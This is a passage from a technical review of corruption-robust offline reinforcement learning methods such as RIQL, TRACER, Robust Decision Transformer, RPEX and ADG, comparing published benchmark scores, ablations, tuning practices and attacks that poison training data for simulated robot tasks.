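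Yang and colleagues note that their term also becomes √ε in that setting, ignoring other constants. They add that their result allows every record to be corrupted, while the bounds of Zhang and colleagues become useless when ε = 1. The results differ when many records are each slightly wrong, because ζ measures the total size of the errors and ε measures only how many records are corrupted. But the difference matters little in practice, as the case with every reward wrong by one millionth shows.

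The square root is not always necessary. *Corruption-Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with General Function Approximation* (2023) also measures cumulative corruption, and for linear environments with good coverage it obtains a corruption term proportional to dζ/n for a dataset of size n. It also proves a matching lower bound that holds even for algorithms that know ζ. If ζ/n were 0.0001, a linear term would be 100 times smaller than a square-root term, ignoring other constants (own arithmetic; the two papers define ζ differently). This suggests that the IQL theorem is loose partly because its proof uses Pinsker's inequality, which introduces the square root.

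Tran, Nika and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Offline Reinforcement Learning with Corruption Robustness*, study cases with more features than records and assume that only s of the d features matter. When the data cover only one good policy, their bound on the loss from corruption grows with √(sε), while the earlier bound of Zhang and colleagues grows with √(dε). With 10,000 features of which 10 matter, that factor is about 32 times smaller (own arithmetic). Their method trains a policy and a value function together, using regression that tolerates false records. They found that the penalty Zhang and colleagues subtract from each estimate becomes far too large when the algorithm does not know which features matter. Like the earlier bounds, theirs includes a loss that more data cannot remove when ε is fixed.

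## Robust IQL as a whole: all elements corrupted, sparse rewards, and tuning

Yang and colleagues attribute most of IQL's robustness to weighted imitation, and they kept it in their Robust IQL (RIQL). RIQL changes how the algorithm computes the weights by combining observation normalisation, the Huber loss and the quantile Q-ensemble in one training loop.

### The training loop and its average scores

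Before training, RIQL normalises every state s and next state s' in the dataset. It then trains for three million steps, drawing 256 records and making three updates at each step.

1. It takes the α-quantile Q_α of the K Q-values for each recorded state and action, and moves V(s) towards the expectile of Q_α, with τ = 0.7.
2. It computes the target r + γV(s') and moves each of the K Q-functions towards it separately, using the Huber loss.
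3. It trains the policy to imitate the recorded actions, with weights exp(β(Q_α(s, a) − V(s))) and β = 3.

This loop is plain IQL when it uses two Q-functions, α = 0, a squared loss for Q and raw states. RIQL keeps the quadratic loss for V, so it limits the influence of extreme targets only when it trains Q.

The main tests corrupt one element in 30% of the records at ε = 1. Yang and colleagues report that RIQL averages 60.0 under random corruption and 56.2 under adversarial corruption, compared with 43.6 and 33.1 for IQL. RIQL loses 17% of its clean score under random corruption and 22% under adversarial corruption, about half as much as IQL. On Hopper, an epoch of 1,000 steps takes 9.2 seconds with RIQL, 8.7 with IQL, 14.1 with EDAC and 22.8 with CQL. A full run therefore takes about 7.7 hours with RIQL and 7.3 with IQL (own arithmetic).

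Much of RIQL's gain over IQL comes from next-state corruption, where IQL's performance collapses. Over the nine settings without next-state corruption, RIQL averages 60.9 and IQL 52.0 under random corruption, and 57.0 and 41.0 under adversarial corruption (averages calculated for this report). On the medium-expert data with random corruption, RIQL averages 95.3 over all twelve settings and IQL 81.5.

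### What each part contributes

Yang and colleagues removed one part of RIQL at a time and measured the average score on Walker2d and Hopper. When they corrupted all four elements, each in a separately drawn 20% of the records, every removal lowered the score, and removing the Huber loss lowered it most. They then repeated the test, corrupting one element at a time.

| Part removed | What takes its place | Where the part helps most |
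|---|---|---|
| Observation normalisation | Raw states | Helps under all four kinds of corruption |
| Quantile Q-ensemble | The smaller of two Q-functions | False states and actions |
| Huber loss | Squared loss | False rewards and next states |

This division fits where the errors enter. Corrupted rewards and next states distort the target for Q, but corrupted states and actions leave it correct, so they may not produce extreme errors for the Huber loss to limit.

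Removing the Huber loss hurt performance most in the mixed test, partly because that test included corrupted next states, as Yang and colleagues point out. On data with only corrupted actions, the ensemble would probably matter more. They do not say whether they retuned the remaining parts after each removal. A low quantile α that works well with the Huber loss may be too pessimistic without it, since extreme targets and pessimism together drive the values down. Some of the performance drop they attribute to removing the Huber loss could therefore come from an α that no longer suits the method.

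### Several elements corrupted at once

Yang and colleagues tested mixed corruption at rates of 10% and 20% per element, with ε = 1 and ε = 2. RIQL beat every other method by a clear margin in their charts. SQL did reasonably well at 10% but failed at 20%. The four elements are corrupted independently, so a 20% rate leaves 41% of the records intact and a 30% rate leaves 24% (own arithmetic).

In their ICLR 2024 summary, Yang and colleagues call RIQL highly robust under diverse corruption. Two other groups have run mixed-corruption tests at the 30% rate, and their results support that description less well. The table averages the published scores over the three robots at ε = 1.

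| Test | Altered elements | IQL | RIQL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and Chen, random | State, action, reward | 34.2 | 34.4 |
| Xu and Chen, adversarial | State, action, reward | 13.8 | 33.2 |
| Yang, Wang and colleagues, random | All four | 20.8 | 23.3 |
| Yang, Wang and colleagues, adversarial | All four | 15.7 | 17.3 |

RIQL has a large lead in only one of the four rows, and three quarters of that lead comes from Hopper, where it scores 60.4 and IQL scores 16.3. Xu and Chen left next states intact, and RIQL gains most when next states are corrupted. That cannot explain the results of Yang, Wang and colleagues, who corrupted all four elements and still found that RIQL averaged only 20.3 over both kinds of corruption, against 18.3 for IQL and 16.0 for behaviour cloning (BC). Their own method, TRACER, averaged 24.5. They had an interest in RIQL scoring poorly, and they list TRACER's settings for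 this test but not RIQL's.

They also varied the corruption rate on Hopper, with random corruption of all four elements. RIQL scored 43.9 at 10%, 55.9 at 20%, 22.5 at 30%, 21.6 at 40% and 15.6 at 50%. The sharp drop between 20% and 30% may occur because the Huber loss relies on correct targets outnumbering false ones. At 20% per element, 36% of the records contain a false reward or a false next state, and at 30% the share is 51% (own arithmetic). This argument is rough, since many false next states change the target only a little and random rewards err in both directions. It also doesn't explain why RIQL did worse at 10% than at 20%, although the spread at 10% was 10.3 points.

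On medium-expert data with the same 30% mixture, RIQL scored 23.6 on Walker2d and 3.9 on Hopper, against 20.6 and 1.4 for IQL. RIQL had scored at least 76 on both robots when only one element was corrupted. TRACER reached 47.0 and 55.5 on the mixture, so it was still possible to learn a better policy from the data.

### Twice the scale

At ε = 2, Yang and colleagues corrupted one element at a time on Walker2d and Hopper. RIQL averaged 71.6 under random corruption, compared with 46.6 for IQL, and 46.6 under adversarial corruption, compared with 20.8 for IQL. It had the highest score in seven of the eight settings under each type of corruption. These averages leave out HalfCheetah, so they are not comparable with the 60.0 and 56.2 above. On the same eight settings at ε = 1, RIQL averages 70.5 under random corruption and 66.0 under adversarial corruption (own calculation).

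Doubling the random noise therefore does not lower RIQL's average score, while doubling the adversarial changes lowers it by 19 points. That loss comes from four settings: corrupted actions on both robots, and corrupted rewards and corrupted next states on Hopper. In the other four, RIQL's score changes by less than 7 points.

IQL is usually the best unmodified algorithm, but CQL does better under adversarial corruption at ε = 2, with an average score of 23.6. This is mainly because CQL scores well when states are corrupted, reaching 63.3 on Walker2d and 52.6 on Hopper.

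### Ant Maze

RIQL averaged 34.5 across the four Ant Maze datasets, IQL 19.4 and CQL 5.2, with 20% of the records corrupted and the corruption scale reduced to 0.3 for both states and next states. BC, Decision Transformer and EDAC scored 0 throughout. The next table splits the averages by corrupted element (own calculation from the published scores).

| Corrupted element | IQL | RIQL |
|---|---|---|
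| State | 4.8 | 20.7 |
| Action | 49.0 | 47.8 |
| Reward | 5.6 | 33.0 |
| Next state | 18.1 | 36.6 |

RIQL does not improve on IQL when the actions are corrupted, probably because that corruption does IQL little harm. RIQL gains the most over IQL when the rewards are corrupted, but the gain is uneven. In one medium maze RIQL scores 61.0 and IQL 12.4, while in the other RIQL scores 22.9 ± 17.9 and IQL 8.3 ± 4.5.

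The gain disappears under heavier corruption. When Yang, Wang and colleagues corrupted all four elements together in the two medium mazes, at the same rate and scales, IQL and RIQL both scored 0.0, while TRACER scored 7.5 and 6.6.

### Tuning without a clean score

RIQL adds three settings to IQL: the number of Q-functions K, the quantile α and the Huber setting δ. Yang and colleagues searched two values of K, three of α and four of δ, 24 combinations in all. They then used a separate combination for each robot, element and kind of corruption. IQL ran with fixed τ and β throughout. The search left out K = 2, the number of Q-functions IQL uses.

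The chosen hyperparameters vary across experiments, with nine different combinations in the twelve random-corruption settings. Only three of the twelve pairs of robot and element keep the same combination under random and adversarial corruption. For corrupted rewards on Hopper, K = 3 and δ = 1 are used when the rewards are random, and K = 5 and δ = 0.1 when their signs are flipped. The sixteen Ant Maze settings use seven combinations, one of them with δ = 0.05, which is not on the stated list of values.

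Someone with a real dataset could not choose settings this way, because they would not know which element was corrupted, how often or in what manner, and would have no clean simulator in which to score the candidates. Trying each policy on the real system would give up the main advantage of offline learning, and estimating its return from the dataset would rely on the same corrupted records. Even with a simulator, running 24 combinations with four seeds each would take about a month of computing for a single case (my estimate from the time per epoch).

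Picking the best of many noisy results also inflates the score. In the main random tests, RIQL's published spread averages 4 points. If that is a standard deviation, a mean over four seeds has a standard error of about 2. The best of 24 equally good combinations of settings would then look 3.9 points better than average by luck alone (own calculation). Yang and colleagues describe no separate test for choosing the settings, so this effect could explain part of the 8.9-point lead outside next-state corruption. The lead under next-state corruption is far too large to explain this way.

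Some individual scores are very uncertain. With adversarial next states, RIQL scores 60.6 ± 21.8 on Walker2d, and a 95% interval from four seeds runs from about 26 to 95 (own arithmetic). The whole interval is still clearly above IQL's score of −0.1. On medium-expert Hopper with corrupted actions, RIQL scores 92.6 ± 38.9 and IQL scores 77.8 ± 16.4, so it is unclear which method is better.

Yang and colleagues offer default values of K = 5, α = 0.1 and δ = 1. Under mixed corruption at a 20% rate, they varied each value while holding the other two at their defaults, and each default gave the best result or nearly the best on Walker2d and Hopper. K mattered more on Walker2d and α more on Hopper. This is the most useful evidence for a practitioner, since unknown corruption probably affects several elements. But only four of the 24 settings in the main tests use this combination, and none of those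 four is an Ant Maze setting. Yang and colleagues also advise a larger α, such as 0.25, if only the next states are corrupted. They publish no average for RIQL with the defaults everywhere, which would show how much of the 60.0 and 56.2 depends on tuning.

Their second answer is that RIQL with a Gaussian policy is more stable and needs less tuning than with the deterministic policy used for the main scores. The Gaussian version could also score higher at a mixed corruption rate of 10%, but the deterministic version did better on average at higher rates, after more careful tuning.

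TRACER, which keeps RIQL's Huber loss, ensemble and weighted imitation, gives some indirect support for using common hyperparameters. Yang, Wang and colleagues used a single combination in nine of the twelve random settings and averaged 61.1, slightly above RIQL, at about twice the computing time. But the Huber threshold κ could still matter greatly. With adversarial rewards on Hopper, TRACER scored 82.2 at κ = 0.01 and 51.3 at κ = 1, though with only two seeds.

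### An attack computed for another learner

Except for rewards, the adversarial rule computes its changes against EDAC's Q-functions. Yang and colleagues' released code runs this search once, saves the corrupted data and reuses them for training. The attack doesn't use the value functions of IQL or RIQL, so it cannot adapt to either method. Yang, Wang and colleagues also used an EDAC critic, so their adversarial tests have the same limitation.

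RIQL's scores show that the adversarial attack on states is not the worst case. At ε = 1, random noise in the states stays within the adversary's limits, so an attacker who knew how RIQL would respond could always do at least as much damage as the noise. Yet RIQL scores higher with adversarially altered states than with randomly altered ones, by 13 points on average and by 42 on Walker2d, much more than the spread between seeds.

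The rule also picks its records at random and lowers the value of good and bad actions alike. Someone attacking RIQL could instead concentrate the changes on bad actions and raise their estimated value. Suppose two actions are equally common in the data. By altering 30% of all records, the attacker could give false, high-value next states to 60% of the records with the worse action, whereas random selection would corrupt only about 30% of them (own arithmetic). Most targets for the worse action would then be false, so the value estimated with the Huber loss would settle near the false one. If the false targets were consistent, the Q-functions would agree on them, and the ensemble would impose no penalty. The policy would then give the worse action a high weight.

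None of these tests aims an attack at RIQL. One could train RIQL on clean data, use its Q and V to choose which records to corrupt and how, and then retrain it on the corrupted data. The aimed reward poisoning described earlier works in a similar way.

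## Small datasets, linked records and online training

The published RIQL scores for the three robots were measured on datasets of 202,000 to 402,000 records. The corruption altered each entry of a record separately, and the agents stopped learning once they began to act. Later experiments changed each of these conditions, and RIQL lost much of its advantage.

### A tenth of the data

In *Tackling Data Corruption in Offline Reinforcement Learning via Sequence Modeling*, Xu, Yang and colleagues (2024) compared value-based methods with Decision Transformer on small, corrupted datasets. They kept a random tenth of the runs in each medium-replay dataset, which left 20,000 to 33,000 records per robot, and altered 30% of the states, actions or rewards at random, with ε = 1. Decision Transformer's inputs include the recent history and the return-to-go, which is the sum of rewards from the current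 step to the end of the run.

The table shows averages over nine settings, which combine three robots with three altered elements. I calculated the reduced-data figures and the losses from the published scores.

| Method | All runs | 10% of runs | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust Decision Transformer | 53.3 | 28.0 | 47% |
| Decision Transformer | 48.9 | 21.2 | 57% |
| RIQL | 47.0 | 13.7 | 71% |
| UWMSG | 35.6 | 10.6 | 70% |
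| CQL | 31.0 | 7.9 | 75% |
| BC | 26.6 | 9.1 | 66% |

RIQL scores nearly the same as Decision Transformer on the full data and 7.5 points lower on a tenth of it. It still scores higher than BC.

Xu and colleagues added six tasks from two other D4RL families. In the Kitchen tasks, a robot arm must operate kitchen objects, and in the Adroit tasks, a robot hand must open a door, use a hammer or move a ball. For Adroit they kept 1% of the expert data, or 50 runs per task. Over all 27 settings, RIQL averaged 29.3, below BC's 31.1 and far below Decision Transformer's 45.1. The next table splits these averages by family (own arithmetic).

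| Task family | BC | RIQL | Decision Transformer | Robust Decision Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Locomotion, 10% of runs | 9.1 | 13.7 | 21.2 | 28.0 |
| Kitchen, all runs | 25.3 | 35.4 | 33.6 | 47.3 |
| Adroit, 1% of runs | 58.9 | 38.9 | 80.6 | 98.2 |

Almost 90% of the gap between RIQL and Decision Transformer comes from Adroit, where the data are expert demonstrations and plain imitation does well. On Kitchen, RIQL is slightly ahead. Xu and colleagues also sampled 2% of the medium and expert locomotion datasets, about 20,000 records each. RIQL and Decision Transformer scored about the same on the medium data (35.1 and 34.8), but Decision Transformer led on the expert data (32.3 against 27.6). A small dataset therefore does not always put RIQL behind, and it hurts RIQL most when the recorded behaviour is good enough to copy.

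### Why estimating values needs more data

In IQL and RIQL, V estimates a state's value from similar states in the dataset. With a tenth of the runs, each state has about a tenth as many similar states. Averaging over 100 similar records reduced the noise from random rewards to a standard error of about 1. Averaging over 10 leaves an error of about 3, as large as the true reward in that example (own arithmetic). The expectile is also estimated from fewer neighbouring actions, and each backup passes the resulting errors to earlier states.

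Decision Transformer computes its return-to-go by adding up recorded rewards, without using learned values. This sum averages out noise along a single run. If the true reward is 3 at every step and 30% of the rewards are random, the recorded return over 1,000 steps is about 2,100 with a standard deviation of about 300 (own arithmetic). The signal is clear even if the dataset contains no similar run. But the return-to-go reflects only one run, so it gives no information about how to join good parts of different runs. That may be why Decision Transformer scored 0 in Ant Maze.

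However, value estimation may not account for the whole gap. When Xu and colleagues replaced RIQL's policy network with the transformer from Decision Transformer and left the value networks unchanged, RIQL improved substantially, most of all on Adroit. The same change did not help UWMSG. So part of RIQL's disadvantage came from its policy using only the current state, although the modified RIQL still performed worse than the robust version of Decision Transformer.

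### Robust Decision Transformer

Robust Decision Transformer (RDT) makes three additions to Decision Transformer, which Xu and colleagues also train to predict rewards as well as actions.

1. Embedding dropout randomly removes 10% or 20% of the internal features that represent each input, so the network cannot rely too heavily on any one of them.
2. Gaussian weighting multiplies each action's or reward's loss by exp(−βδ²), where δ is the current prediction error. At β = 1, an error of 1 gives a weight of 0.37 and an error of 2 gives 0.018 (own arithmetic).
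3. Iterative correction looks for actions or rewards whose prediction errors are outliers and permanently replaces them with the network's predictions. It starts halfway through training, when 80% to 90% of the actions it flags are truly false.

IQL weights a record by its estimated advantage, while RDT weights it by how well it fits the rest of the data. RDT therefore needs no value function, but it could give little weight to a good but rare action.

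Gaussian weighting contributed the most of the three additions in the ablations. RDT's gain over Decision Transformer was largest when an adversary altered the actions. Xu and colleagues computed this attack with the Q-function of an IQL agent trained on clean data. Under this attack, RDT averaged 45.3, Decision Transformer 22.1, RIQL 19.2 and BC 6.3.

RDT also trains faster than RIQL. On the Walker2d data, it took 1.3 hours against 4.1 for RIQL on the same type of GPU, because it needed a tenth as many epochs. Xu and colleagues chose RDT's settings for each task family instead of each dataset, so it received less tuning than RIQL. But they corrected actions only when the actions were false and rewards only when the rewards were false, and a practitioner would not know which were false. They did not correct states, because predicting and replacing them lowered the scores.

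### Matching RIQL's published scores

On the full datasets, Xu and colleagues could not match all the RIQL scores that Yang, Zhong and colleagues had published. On Hopper, they got 59.6 under random action corruption, where the published score is 90.6, and 59.6 under random reward corruption, where the published score is 84.8. Their HalfCheetah scores were within 2 points of the published ones. Unfamiliarity with the method probably doesn't explain the gaps, since Rui Yang, Jiawei Xu and Lei Han worked on both papers.

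They attribute the result to training time. They trained RIQL for 1,000 epochs, or one million steps, while the published runs lasted three million steps. From RIQL's learning curve under action corruption, they inferred that it may need longer to converge on the full data.

A third set of runs supports this. *Robust Policy Expansion for Offline-to-Online RL under Diverse Data Corruption* reports offline scores from the official RIQL code after two million steps. The table averages these scores over the three robots for random corruption at a rate of 30% and ε = 1 (averages calculated for this report).

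| Source of the RIQL scores | Training steps | False actions | False rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | 1 million | 57.8 | 60.4 |
| *Robust Policy Expansion* | 2 million | 68.4 | 66.1 |
| Yang, Zhong and colleagues | 3 million | 72.7 | 70.5 |

Scores rise with training time in both columns. The three groups may also have differed in other settings, so evaluating a single set of runs at all three points would give better evidence. The discrepancy matters less for the small datasets, where Xu and colleagues found that RIQL converged within 1,000 epochs.

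### When one false state spoils two records

Xu and colleagues store each dataset as whole runs and cut it into (s, a, r, s') records afterwards. A false state then appears in two records, as s' in one and s in the next, so next-state corruption is no longer a separate category. If 30% of the states are false, about 51% of the records contain at least one false state (own arithmetic). The RIQL benchmark corrupts only one of the two copies, so the same rate affects 30% of the records.

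In the RIQL benchmark, a false s' no longer matches the s of the following record. If the dataset keeps the original order, a program could find nearly every false next state by comparing the two and repair it by copying the other. RIQL does not do this. Storing whole runs imitates a faulty sensor better, but it makes this comparison useless because both copies are then false.

According to Xu and colleagues, RIQL and UWMSG are sensitive to state corruption because both methods learn Q from the next state. On the full datasets, RIQL averages 22.7 with corrupted states, against 42.1 for Decision Transformer. RIQL leads by 5.4 points with corrupted actions and by 8.1 with corrupted rewards, so it trails overall only because of its result with corrupted states.

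The size of the effect is hard to establish. In the linked test, RIQL scored 16.7 points below its published average of 39.4 for false observations. It also lost 14.9 points with false actions, which linking does not affect, so shorter training could explain most of the drop with false observations.

Linking may even help IQL in one respect. When only s' is false, no loss trains V at the false state, and on Hopper IQL's values collapse and it scores 1.3. When the false state is also the s of the next record, the V-loss trains V there on the action and outcome that really followed, so the target r + γV(ŝ') can be roughly right. IQL scored 47.6 on Hopper in the linked test by Liu and colleagues, who developed the data-repair method ADG. This comparison is also uncertain. Their RIQL scores are identical to those of Xu and colleagues, which suggests that they used the same shorter training, and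 the collapse may need more time to develop.

### Continuing to learn online

An agent trained offline can later collect its own data. *Robust Policy Expansion* examines what happens when both phases contain false records. Its main experiments alter half of the online records and the usual 30% of the offline ones. The agent still acts on true observations, because the corruption happens when the program stores the new experience.

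The paper traces the problem to heavy tails in the policy's distribution, measured by excess kurtosis (0 for a normal distribution) over 5,000 samples on Hopper. Excess kurtosis was about 0.3 for an IQL policy trained on clean data and much higher when any element of the data was corrupted. RIQL's policy had heavier tails than IQL's, even though RIQL had reduced the tails of the Q-targets. Heavy tails do little harm in an offline test, where the agent takes its most probable action, but an agent that explores samples from the whole distribution, so heavy tails lead it to try poor actions.

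A Gaussian policy has no heavy tails in any single state, so if the sampled policies were Gaussian, the measured tails must come from pooling states with different means or spreads. That would indicate that the policy varies erratically across states, more than that it tends to choose extreme actions in each one.

The remedy builds on policy expansion (PEX), an earlier method that freezes the offline policy and trains a second policy beside it. At each step both propose an action, and PEX chooses between them with probabilities proportional to exp(Q/α). Robust policy expansion (RPEX) adds a correction based on the advantage divided by the probability of the action:

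weight = exp(Q(s, a_i)/α) + κ · clip((Q(s, a_i) − V(s)) / π_i(a_i|s)).

The clip limits the correction to between −10,000 and 100, so the correction mainly penalizes actions that are both poor and improbable. The usual settings are 1/α = 3 and κ = 0.1.

The printed formula differs from the paper's derivation, which puts the correction inside the exponential. The printed version can give a poor action a negative weight, which cannot be turned into a probability, so a new implementation needs a rule for that case. An example with the derived form shows the intended effect. Suppose V = 0, one proposal has Q = −0.5 and probability density 0.01, and the other has Q = 0.2 and density 0.5. PEX would choose the poor action 11% of the time, and the derived form of RPEX would choose it 0.08% (own arithmetic).

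The table gives averages over the three robots after one million online steps, starting from RIQL's offline policy (own arithmetic from the published scores).

| False element | Before online training | RIQL continued | RIQL with PEX | RPEX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State | 43.4 | 22.5 | 30.8 | 42.0 |
| Action | 68.4 | 64.8 | 90.9 | 103.1 |
| Reward | 66.1 | 69.8 | 83.0 | 91.6 |
| Next state | 55.5 | 62.3 | 61.7 | 63.9 |
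| All four | 58.4 | 54.9 | 66.6 | 75.2 |

Continuing to train online with RIQL alone lowered its average score, while RPEX added almost 17 points. Starting from plain IQL, RPEX raised the average from 44.5 to 59.1, but with corrupted next states the score stayed at about 18 because exploration did not make up for value estimates that had already failed.

With false observations, even RPEX ended slightly below its starting point. On Hopper, RIQL with PEX fell from 78.3 to 45.9. The paper attributes these declines to poor action choices and distorted backups, both caused by the false observations. Since the agent sees true states when it acts, false observations can lead to poor actions only through what the policy has learned from false records.

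RPEX did perform better with false states when it replaced IQL's policy weight with the one from AlignIQL, exp(−η(Q − V)²). At η = 3, a record with an advantage of 2 gets a weight of about 0.000006, whereas IQL's formula at β = 3 gives it the maximum of 100 (own arithmetic). This fits the suspicion that overestimated advantages at false states let a few records dominate IQL's policy training. When other elements were corrupted, IQL's usual weight worked better.

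These gains involve some tuning to the type of corruption. RPEX makes four updates per online step when actions are corrupted and one otherwise, and it uses the AlignIQL weight only when states are corrupted. The baselines' settings were also tuned by search. An RPEX epoch takes 66% longer than one with RIQL alone (own calculation). A deterministic policy, which gave RIQL its best offline scores, did worse online because it explores only through small added noise.

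### TRACER and entropy

Yang, Wang and colleagues argue that RIQL does not account for the uncertainty caused by corrupting several elements of the data at once. Their method, TRACER, learns a distribution of values for each record.

TRACER also treats the recorded state, action and reward as evidence about that distribution. Three extra networks each reconstruct one of these elements from the value and the rest of the record. One part of the loss keeps the reconstruction close to the recorded element, and another keeps the value similar when the reconstruction replaces that element. This ties the value to the whole record, so one false entry should have less influence if the others contradict it.

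Each record then gets a weight of 1/exp(H), where H is the entropy of its value distribution after rescaling within the batch. Raising a record's entropy by 1 reduces its weight to 37% of what it was. RIQL lowers the estimated value of a doubtful record, while TRACER reduces the record's influence on training. As the paper presents the rule, the weight applies to the reconstruction terms but not to the ordinary update towards r + γV(s'), which is where a false next state enters. A correct record of a rare event could also have high entropy and lose weight.

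On medium-replay data, TRACER beats RIQL by about 4 points when all four elements are corrupted, but by only 1 or 2 points when one is (58.1 against 56.2 under adversarial corruption). TRACER takes twice as long to train, which is hard to justify for the smaller gain. In these tests, as in the RIQL benchmark, each record is corrupted separately.

### Repairing the data first

Liu and colleagues see a limitation in both TRACER and RIQL, which leave the false records in the dataset. ADG repairs the data with two diffusion models and, like sharpness-aware minimisation, leaves IQL's three losses unchanged.

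Such a model normally trains on clean examples with noise added during training. If some examples are already corrupted, it learns to reproduce their errors. ADG avoids this by first adding so much noise to every example that false and true records look almost alike, and it trains its first model only at that noise level and above. The noise must be strong enough to hide the corruption without destroying useful information. ADG missed the fewest false records at the middle of the three levels tested.

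The trained model then estimates how much noise each original record contains, and ADG flags records above a threshold for the second model to rewrite. If the threshold is very low, the second model has too little data, and if it is high, that data includes too many false records.

Liu and colleagues also tested deleting every false record, using perfect knowledge of which were false. Performance did not fully recover, especially on small datasets, and Decision Transformer could not handle the gaps left by deletion. For IQL and similar methods, ADG did about as well as perfect deletion. This suggests that IQL benefits mainly from removing false values, while Decision Transformer benefits mainly from keeping the sequence whole.

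The next table gives averages over twelve tasks, including the reduced locomotion and Adroit datasets, before and after the repair.

| Corruption | IQL | RIQL | Decision Transformer | RDT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random, states | 24.9 → 37.4 | 24.7 → 40.2 | 45.0 → 58.3 | 51.9 → 57.8 |
| Random, states, actions and rewards | 19.0 → 34.0 | 22.9 → 37.0 | 32.7 → 41.0 | 51.8 → 55.7 |
| Adversarial, states | 32.2 → 37.9 | 31.1 → 39.4 | 46.2 → 60.4 | 51.3 → 57.6 |
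| Adversarial, states, actions and rewards | 33.6 → 42.0 | 27.5 → 39.4 | 47.8 → 54.1 | 41.7 → 49.3 |

Plain IQL on repaired data beats RIQL on unrepaired data in every row. The repair requires training two diffusion models before IQL training starts, and it needs a dataset that preserves the order of its records.

Each method addresses a different weakness in RIQL. The rows below come from different tests, so the scores are comparable only within a row.

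| Method | What RIQL lacks | RIQL | Method | Cost relative to RIQL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RDT | A way to learn well from few records | 29.3 | 57.8 | About a third of the training time |
| RPEX | Reliable exploration online | 54.9 | 75.2 | 66% longer per epoch |
| TRACER | A measure of uncertainty across all elements | 20.3 | 24.5 | About twice the training time |
| ADG with RIQL | Clean data to learn from | 24.7 | 40.2 | Two diffusion models to train first |

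Repairing corrupted data does not remove IQL's difficulty with small datasets. On a tenth of the locomotion runs with random state corruption, repair with ADG raised IQL's average score from 10.1 to 15.8, but Decision Transformer averaged 20.1 on the unrepaired data. With all the runs, IQL averaged 43.0 on repaired data and Decision Transformer 42.1 on unrepaired data (own arithmetic).
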